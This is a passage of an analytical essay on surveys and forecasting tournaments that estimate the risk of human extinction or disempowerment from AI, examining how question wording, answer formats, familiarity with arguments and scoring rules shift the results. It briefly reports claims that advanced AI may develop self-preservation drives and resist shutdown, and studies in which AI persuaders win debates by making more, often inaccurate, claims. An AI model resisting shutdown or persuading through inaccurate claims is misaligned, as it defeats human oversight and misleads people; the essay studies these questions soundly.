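Each respondent in 2023 also received one of three questions about extinction. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives their full wording. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and they differed in the cause and the period:

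| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The paper's text once describes the last column as the share answering "greater than" 10%, while its abstract uses "at least". Because 10% is a common answer, the difference could be large. "At least" is right, because the median answer for the risk from loss of control was exactly 10%. If 51% of people had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too.

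Adding a 100-year limit lowered the answers, as it should, because a catastrophe could also happen later. Specifying loss of control should have lowered them too, because advances in AI could also cause extinction in other ways, such as through a war fought with weapons that AI designed and people fully controlled. One person who gave 10% to extinction from loss of control and 5% to extinction from AI advances in general would be contradicting themselves, because the second includes the first.

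No one person's answers could show that mistake, because each person saw only one version. The inconsistency is between groups, and chance may have put slightly more worried people in one of them. If the two wordings were equivalent, a gap of four points in this direction would appear about one time in twenty. But the 2022 survey produced the same two medians, 5% and 10%, from about 150 answers to each question, so chance is a less convincing explanation.

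Psychologists have documented a similar error, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. The phrase about control describes a specific way for things to go wrong, while respondents asked about "future AI advances" have to think of one themselves. If this is the cause, it's unclear which answer to trust. Respondents who saw the broader question may have overlooked a danger they would take seriously if reminded of it, or the reminder may have made the danger seem more likely than it is.

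The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the effect. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%, but that was enough to move the median into the cluster of answers at 10%. The means, 16.2% and 19.4%, are closer together.

A larger discrepancy appears when the same respondents answer in a different format. Almost everyone who answered an extinction question had also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, roughly half the mean for extinction or disempowerment when the survey asked about it alone. One would expect it to be higher, since "extremely bad" is the looser description and the five-way question assumed that HLMI will exist. Some people may have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad", which had a mean of 18%. But it also seems likely that people give a catastrophe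 a higher probability when asked about it alone than when they have to divide 100% between it and four other outcomes.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

The largest effect on record comes from a survey of the general public. In a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study, Karger and colleagues asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity goes extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample read examples of probabilities before answering in the form "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

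The first of these is a fall by a factor of 750,000. The follow-up changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. People may naturally write "very unlikely" as 1% on a percentage scale, and as a number in the millions after reading about lightning and presidents. A cleaner experiment would also give some people the examples with percentages, and others the "1 in X" format with only everyday examples such as dice and shared birthdays.

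The low answers may not reflect people's beliefs any better than the high ones. The median of 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes is lower than one of the examples, the newborn's chance of becoming president, and those examples may have pulled answers down as strongly as percentages had pulled them up. AI's share of the total risk changed much less, from two fifths in percentages to half in odds. These people may have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but almost no idea how large either risk is.

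Katja Grace doubts that AI researchers' answers would shift as much. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, she responds to the worry that a researcher who writes 5% really means something like one in a million. She argues that someone who believed that but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, and she thinks it would be strange if those were all attempts to write tiny numbers. As of October 2025, she knew of only one observation of the effect.

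Her first argument is weaker than it looks, because it applies equally to the college graduates, whose median was also 5% and still moved to 1 in 15 million. The argument works only if respondents start with a real estimate and distort it when they write it down. If they have no estimate until they see the form, they can get 5% from one form and odds of one in millions from another without rounding anything.

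Her argument from experience is better. People who think about AI risk at length come across other rare events, so if such examples reliably lowered estimates, the researchers who had thought most about the subject should give very low numbers. Their estimates are similar to those of other researchers or somewhat higher. Selection could explain part of this, since worried people think about the subject more. But researchers who formed opinions before the survey do have existing views that their answers in a new format could contradict, and most of them use small probabilities in their work.

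All this suggests that experts would shift less than the public, but even a much smaller shift would matter. Suppose experts' answers fell a third as far as the public's on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about 91 (the cube root of 750,000). A median of 5% would become about 1 in 1,800. Governments might still act on a risk of that size, but a newspaper would describe it very differently from a 5% risk. A survey could measure the shift with little extra work by giving a random tenth of the researchers it polls the "1 in X" version.

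### Prompted or open questions

All of these questions mentioned extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) instead used an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team, at University College London, invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers in the summer of 2024, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to this question, 3.4% named an existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

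O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the attention that long-term risks receive. They also argue that the AI Impacts survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking them for probabilities hid how uncertain and varied their views are. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not".

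The open question cannot support that answer, because each person named only their greatest worry. Suppose every researcher thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and was certain to spread misinformation. They might all write "misinformation", and the share naming existential risk would be zero. As Grace told Scientific American, "the different concerns all add together". When AI Impacts asked people how concerned they were about each of eleven scenarios, every scenario was rated a "substantial" or "extreme" concern by more than 30% of them.

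The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They used 51 categories and assigned each answer to up to three. "Alignment and control", which covers worries about keeping AI in line with human values, was a separate category with 4.0%, and "disempowerment" was another with 1.0%. Together the three come to up to 8.4%. Adding the vaguer categories for advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified safety fears (1.6%) would bring the total to up to 12%, which is higher than malicious use. The true totals may be lower because some answers may appear in more than one category. Broader categories could have made loss of control the leading worry, though they might also have merged malicious use with misuse, and that combined category would then have ranked first.

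AI Impacts has the stronger case on sampling. In its FAQ, it puts the London survey's response rate at 4% and its own at 15%, and criticises the London team for reporting no effort to measure who had declined to answer. But better sampling would not reconcile the two results, because an open question shows what people think of first, while a prompted one shows what they will say about a danger once someone has mentioned it.

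Open questions about extinction also produce few mentions of AI. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes a survey in which the Existential Risk Observatory asked the public for the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI. An open question prevents people from endorsing a risk they had never heard of before seeing it on a list, but it also misses risks they know about and would rate highly if reminded. Researchers who want to know both what people think of unprompted and how they rate listed risks can ask the open question first and show the list afterwards.

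### Dates, danger and the word "plausible"

People can also use a poll about one subject as evidence about another. In September 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* in MIT Technology Review. It responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* warned about AI and drew on a survey he had conducted with Vincent Müller. That survey pooled four groups, including people at a conference on the philosophy of AI and members of a Greek AI association, and Etzioni thought they were a poor sample of the field.

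Etzioni instead asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when we would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never". Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5% of respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

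Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, replied in the same magazine that the poll had asked about timing, not danger. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". Müller and Bostrom had asked directly about consequences, and their respondents gave about a one in three chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

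Dafoe and Russell were right about the wording, and the first AI Impacts survey, from the same year, supports them. Its respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, 45 years away, yet their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. A typical respondent would have counted as unworried in Etzioni's poll. Etzioni's complaint about the sample was also reasonable, but his poll asked about dates, and a better sample would not have made it measure risk.

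Michael and colleagues used another format in a 2022 survey, asking authors at computational linguistics conferences whether they agreed that it is "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Grace and colleagues report that 327 people from a target population of 6,323 took part, and that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

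The 36% is close to the 38% of AI Impacts respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, but this is probably a coincidence. "Plausible" has no agreed probability, so one researcher might use it for anything above 1%, while another might deny that an outcome with a 10% chance is plausible because it probably won't happen. The statement also excludes deliberate misuse of AI, covers only this century, and sets a threshold well short of extinction. Some of these choices would raise agreement and others would lower it, but the size of each effect can't be worked out from a single percentage.

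Questions about general mood show even less about how much risk respondents see. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors that Grace and colleagues cite, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. An optimist in that poll could still have given extinction a 5% chance, as nearly half of the optimists in the AI Impacts survey did.

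Results can also differ when the wording is the same. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers the AI Impacts question about five outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys before and after. The difference must come from something other than the wording, such as who answered or what else they had just read.

### Predicting the panel instead of the world

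The Forecasting Research Institute misreported the answers to a 2025 question on a much more elaborate survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP surveys more than 300 experts every month, with superforecasters (generalists who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments) and members of the public for comparison. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030, then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute reported these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress, although the question had asked for shares of panelists.

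Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, first objected to the choice of scenarios. The slow scenario already included AI that can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take around eight hours, and household robots that make coffee and unload dishwashers in some homes. Respondents could not choose stagnation or "none of these". Calling this scenario slow may lead respondents to treat it as the minimum and raise their own forecasts.

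Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied that respondents only had to choose the "best matching" scenario, so the slow-progress scenario also covered anything slower. The instructions also told them that reasonable people might disagree with the labels. Some panellists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. A longer list would have covered more futures, but it would have taken longer to read and perhaps made the answers worse. Murphy's points answer the objection that sceptics had no option for their forecasts. The labels may still have affected which scenario people chose, but we can't tell from a single version of the question.

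Bouchard later added a separate objection, that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Let q be an expert's probability that progress will be rapid. Let h be the share of the panel the expert expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and f the share expected to choose it if it isn't. The expected share is then

$$s = qh + (1-q)f.$$

Three experts can hold very different beliefs and all answer 23%:

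| | Chance of rapid progress (q) | Share choosing "rapid" if it is (h) | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't (f) | Expected share (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Expert B | 10% | 86% | 16% | 23% |
| Expert C | 0% | any | 23% | 23% |

Expert C is certain that progress won't be rapid, but thinks 23% of the panel will misjudge it. Reporting C's answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress would be wrong. The share equals the probability for someone like A, who expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, or for someone who expects the panel's mistakes to cancel out.

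Even A might not write 23%. Bouchard compares the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone trying to name the most likely figure will write 0% if they think the chance of an eruption is 49%, and 100% if they think it is 51%. Someone trying to minimise their expected squared error will write 49% or 51% instead. LEAP scored answers by squared error, so A's best answer was 23%, but only a respondent who thought about the scoring would know that. At least one superforecaster later said they had misread the question. The institute dropped a different question, about students' use of AI, because so many people had misunderstood it.

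The institute asked indirectly because it wants to learn who forecasts well, and it can only reward accuracy if it can check the outcome. It will be able to check the panel's votes in 2030, even though whether progress was "rapid" will still be a matter of opinion. Murphy also argued that a group's later judgement is more reliable than any one member's, and thought the report could still present the results as probabilities if it added the words "best matching". Adding those words deals with the missing options, but Expert C's 23% is still not a probability.

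By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the wording. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world best matches the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but nobody can recover from the answers what the respondents believed about AI. The institute could have avoided the problem by asking experts separately for their own probability of rapid progress, which no one could score, and for a forecast of the panel's vote, which the institute could score. Defending the survey, Murphy said that LEAP would test framing effects within the panel and publish the results.

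### What better design can and cannot fix

Randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question is the most useful remedy, because it measures a bias that would otherwise be unknown. It can also show that a change makes little difference. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half of the respondents an extra example of such research, which was reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' answers barely differed. People may have firmer views on research priorities than on the probability of extinction, or one more example may have been too small a change to matter.

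But randomly assigning question versions can only reveal the effects of differences the survey included. All of the AI Impacts questions about extinction asked for percentages, so their agreement on medians of 5% or 10% doesn't show what a "1 in X" format would have produced. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, "depending on how we asked". Reporting this range is more honest than reporting a single figure, but it covers only four questions, and the spread across all reasonable wordings could be much wider.

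If the wording stays the same from one survey to the next, a question that biases answers in a consistent direction can still detect a change in opinion. Even in the fixed-years format, which gives later dates, the 2023 forecast for HLMI was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast. This makes the shift towards earlier dates more believable than any particular date.

Pretesting catches misunderstandings before a survey goes out to thousands of people. AI Impacts had test respondents explain aloud, as they took the survey, what they thought the questions meant and how they reached their answers. The same exercise might have revealed the ambiguity in the LEAP question, if one tester had given a probability of rapid progress and another a guess about votes. Pretesting works less well for framing effects, because a tester can fully understand both "every task" and "every occupation" and still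 give dates decades apart.

No survey design can show which of two wordings gives the right number when respondents understand both. Grace and colleagues accept that when seemingly unimportant changes move answers this far, even the average answer to a particular question may be a poor guide to the truth. Averaging across versions doesn't help much, because the result depends on which versions the survey writer includes and how many people see each. Careful wording can make a question clearer, but respondents who have never formed an estimate will still have to invent one on the spot.

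## Do experts who know the arguments worry more?

Giving more weight to people who know the arguments, with familiarity as a stand-in for argument quality, is one way to limit the effect of invented estimates. Several studies have found that these people are more worried, which some readers take as a sign that the arguments are good.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought more about the question were slightly more worried. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. If the two groups were equally large, weighting their answers equally would give 7%, and giving the group that had thought more three times the weight would give 8%.

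A more dramatic figure from the same survey is probably a mistake. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But another table in their appendix lists a median of 5% for both groups. If that median is right, at least half of each group answered 5% or less, so 71% of one group can't have answered above 10%. The 71% also conflicts with the 38% for the whole sample. If it were correct, these two groups would account for about 1,000 of the survey's roughly 1,030 answers above 10%, leaving fewer than 30 among the 970 people in between.

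### What Field's respondents knew

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked about familiarity in more detail. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field sent a survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the people invited had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the project. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

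Respondents rated their knowledge of eight concepts, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well":

| Concept | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to control and evaluate AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
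| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if we were wiser, better informed and had reflected longer | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
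| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | Networks of variables in which each depends directly only on its neighbours | 41% |

Of the respondents, 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. The share was 23% for scalable oversight, 21% for instrumental convergence and 8% for coherent extrapolated volition. The paper's abstract describes the 21% as the share who had "heard of" instrumental convergence, which understates respondents' familiarity with the term.

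The scale also measures vocabulary more than understanding. Anyone who has trained a neural network in the usual way has used empirical risk minimisation, yet 43% of these experts barely recognised the name. Similarly, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, so many of them accepted the main idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

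That was one of nine statements that Field asked respondents to rate, and the answers formed two patterns. People with a "controllable tool" outlook tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own (37% of all respondents agreed), that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI (35%), and that catastrophic risks are overstated (43%). People with an "uncontrollable agent" outlook expected AIs to have self-preservation drives and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77%). The outlooks overlap. Since 43% and 77% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

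Respondents who knew the safety concepts leaned towards the agent outlook. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Of those who knew instrumental convergence that well, 29% thought AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with research than disagreement with its premises".

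The evidence for this is thin. Only 20 to 25 people knew scalable oversight, so the 15% is three or four of them. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The safety researchers alone may have produced most of that correlation. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably seven of them. They averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If these seven were also two points more familiar with the term than everyone else, they would create a correlation of about −0.16 even with none among the other respondents.

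Field also tested whether reading the arguments changes minds. Each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *Wired* article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. However, the passages took under five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

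### When someone explains the arguments

Field based the nine statements on objections that researchers had raised in interviews with Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford. In early 2022 Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented two arguments that highly intelligent systems will be dangerous. One was that they will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and the other was that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited in pursuing their goals.

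Researchers were split on both arguments. Of the 95 who responded to the first, 55 said at some point that it was valid. Those who disagreed gave reasons, which a poll would not have recorded. Some expected testing to catch the problem before anyone deployed the systems. Others thought that alignment doesn't need to be perfect, or that designers would choose objectives that avoid the danger.

Prior knowledge made only a small difference. Gates reports in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that people who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were "weakly but fairly robustly" more likely to be sympathetic. About 25 of the roughly 40 who had heard of AI alignment accepted the first argument, compared with 30 of the roughly 57 who had not. Researchers who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index, a measure of publications and citations. But seniority made little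 difference in the much larger AI Impacts survey, so the h-index gap may be due to chance.

Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five to six months later, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work because of it. This is impressive for a single conversation, but the answers don't show whether the researchers had become more or less worried. Few of those Gates first approached had agreed to talk, so the 97 who did may also have been unusually open to persuasion. They all heard the case from one person, who was concerned about the risk.

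### The audience for Nate Soares

The Harvard event in March 2026 gives clearer evidence about the direction of change. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin wrote up the results together.

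Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event, choosing from seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. Using the midpoint of each range, their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for 6 and stayed the same for 54. People also became more confident in their answers, especially newcomers. Prior familiarity with the arguments made a large difference to the shift:

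| Prior familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than newcomers. Afterwards, the newcomers' worry had risen above theirs. So the pattern in the other studies, that people who know the arguments worry more, can disappear or reverse when the audience changes. This result doesn't refute that pattern, since the event's title probably attracted newcomers who were already alarmed.

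*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had no control group, so it can't show how much of the shift came from the arguments. Some people may have given higher answers the second time because they had thought about the question for an hour, or because they felt the occasion called for it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the true shift was smaller.

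There was also no opposing speaker. Kestin raised objections, but only as a questioner, and Soares had the last word on most of them. A sceptic with 13 minutes and a book of their own might have lowered the newcomers' estimates by just as much. The experts moved least, perhaps because they had already taken the arguments into account, but in that case they would have moved little whether the arguments were good or bad.

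### Why greater worry doesn't show better arguments

The inference from familiarity with the arguments to their quality has three steps: people who know the arguments worry more, they worry more because they know the arguments, and arguments that persuade informed people are probably good. The studies give the first step some support, although the effect is small and the Harvard audience is an exception. The other two steps are much weaker.

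Self-selection could produce the whole pattern. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI to begin with. If 60% of the worried read about the risk and 20% of the others do, there will be 280 readers, 120 of them worried. So 43% of readers would be worried, compared with 11% of non-readers, even though reading changed nobody's mind. Grace and colleagues warn that self-selection could also explain their result.

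One-sided exposure is a separate problem, because it can change people's minds and still mislead them. The safety terms on Field's list come from a literature written largely by people who take the risk seriously, and the list has no matching terms from sceptics. A survey that asked people to define "trine" and "ascendant" would probably find that those who know most about astrology believe in it most. Unlike astrology, AI safety has experiments and mathematics behind parts of it, but a vocabulary test doesn't measure the evidence for a field's claims.

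Some sceptics also know the arguments for AI risk well. Field opens with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who puts it below 1%. Both have argued about AI risk in public for years and would presumably do well on any test of familiarity, so weighting by familiarity doesn't help in choosing between their estimates. One of Field's respondents objected to a passage that extended past trends into the future, saying that by the same logic transistors would eventually be smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom. Others may accept much of the argument and disagree about timing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Weighting by familiarity may justify giving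 less weight to people who have never encountered the arguments, but not to people who have studied and rejected them.

### Persuasion without accuracy

Even if the arguments change informed people's minds, that is weak evidence that the arguments are good. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for the same ten positions on UK policy in text conversations with members of the public. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the positions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something unrelated. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Because both groups defended the same positions, this difference came from the persuaders,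 not from whether the positions were right.

The AI systems seem to have won by making more claims. When the researchers limited an AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the experiment's conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the training and prompting methods that made AI systems more persuasive also made them less accurate.

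These listeners were members of the public, and AI researchers might be better at spotting false claims about their own field. But much of the argument about AI risk concerns future systems, where there is little to check claims against. Forecasting tournaments that give prizes for persuasive rationales have the same problem, unless the judges can check the claims. In the 2026 study, the effect on people who had talked to an AI also faded, from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The Harvard study measured opinions only on the day, so its shifts may have faded just as much.

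### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better study would recruit researchers without mentioning risk, pay them, and randomly assign them to read the case for concern, the case against it, both, or an unrelated article of the same length. Random assignment removes self-selection because worried people would be about equally common in every group. If worry leads to reading and reading has no effect, the case for concern will change nobody's views. If one-sided exposure is the explanation, the case for concern will change the views of people who read it alone, but not of those who also read the case against. If the arguments are good, some of the effect should remain among people who read both, and should last at least six months. A survey as large as the one AI Impacts ran in 2023 could have nearly 700 people in each group, compared with Field's 22.

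The study should also measure understanding directly, instead of asking respondents to rate their own familiarity. Sceptics could summarise the argument for concern and worried researchers the argument against it, and people who hold each view could judge whether the summaries of it are fair. A respondent who passes has understood the opposing argument, while one who fails may have learned only its vocabulary.

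Separating quality from persuasive skill also requires giving some readers a damaged copy of each case, with a premise removed or a figure falsified. If the damaged copy is as persuasive as the original, these readers aren't responding to quality, and their change of mind is weak evidence about the argument. Both sides would need to agree beforehand that the damage matters. This should be easy for a falsified figure but harder for a missing premise, since they may already disagree about which premises the argument needs.

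## Forecasting tournaments and panels: giving weight to accuracy

Persuasion is a poor guide to truth, but anyone can check a forecast once the outcome is known. People who reason well should also forecast well, so it seems sensible to give more weight to those whose past forecasts were accurate. This is difficult to apply to AI risk because the available records cover a few years of elections, prices and test scores, while the question is about a catastrophe that has never happened.

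The largest attempt to set expertise against forecasting skill is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change. (A summary of the AI results by the institute and Rose Hadshar gives the two numbers the other way round, but its own tables count 88 superforecasters.)

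### From private forecasts to mixed teams

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the institute merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the combined teams debated and forecast again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants wrote rationales at every stage, about five million words in all.

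Participants first made their forecasts in private, so the institute recorded their answers before discussion could make them more alike. It could also compare each person's first and last forecasts to see what the debate had changed.

Everyone answered the main questions about extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events. The institute spent around six months on definitions. It defined an AI extinction as AI reducing the human population below 5,000, and an AI catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. Both are narrower than existential catastrophe, because neither includes a world in which AI permanently disempowers people without killing them.

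### Paying for forecasts about 2100

Bonuses for accuracy work well when the outcome arrives soon. The institute set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule, which is a rule under which people expect to do best by stating what they believe. Squared error is the standard example. If someone believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the expected penalty is

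$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term is the same whatever they report, so the penalty is smallest when p equals q.

A bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate participants, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will answer. Participants gave their own forecast, which did not affect their pay, then predicted the superforecasters' answer and the experts' answer. They earned more the closer those predictions were. For example, an expert who put the risk at 20% but expected other experts to say 3% should have written 3% as the prediction of the experts' answer.

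Karger described an experiment that supports the method. The researchers divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and asked them to forecast events whose outcomes would soon be known. One group received no reward for accuracy, another was rewarded based on what happened, and the third was rewarded for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unrewarded group.

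This result depends on the target group being worth imitating. As Karger pointed out, someone paid to predict a random New Yorker's answer to a complex question might just write 50%. Superforecasters had a record on the kind of question in the experiment, but nobody has one on extinction by 2100. If superforecasters are wrong about extinction, reciprocal scoring rewards people for reproducing their mistake. The tournament's headline numbers also come mainly from participants' own forecasts, which no one paid them to get right.

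### An eightfold gap on extinction

The institute and Hadshar give these medians for AI:

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for catastrophe by then is about six times as high. A government that multiplied the probability of extinction by the harm it would cause would value prevention about eight times as highly if it trusted the experts rather than the superforecasters.

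Forecasts varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. One participant later reported having put AI extinction at 22%. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median tournament forecast was 0.225%, two fifths lower than the full group's, though only about ten people were left out. For AI experts, the median fell from 3% to 2% when the same comparison kept 21 of the original 29 people. Because the medians change so much when a few people are left out, they are a rough guide to what each group thinks.

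The experts were no more alarmed than the superforecasters about extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where the geological record gives some idea of the frequency. Both groups put the chance at about 0.004%. Both also expected advanced AI. The experts' median date for a system with a long list of specified abilities was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The groups differed more about what such AI would do to the world than about whether it would exist. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

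The follow-up survey shows this more directly. Participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, with AGI defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or change the world as much. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high when both groups assumed the same timetable.

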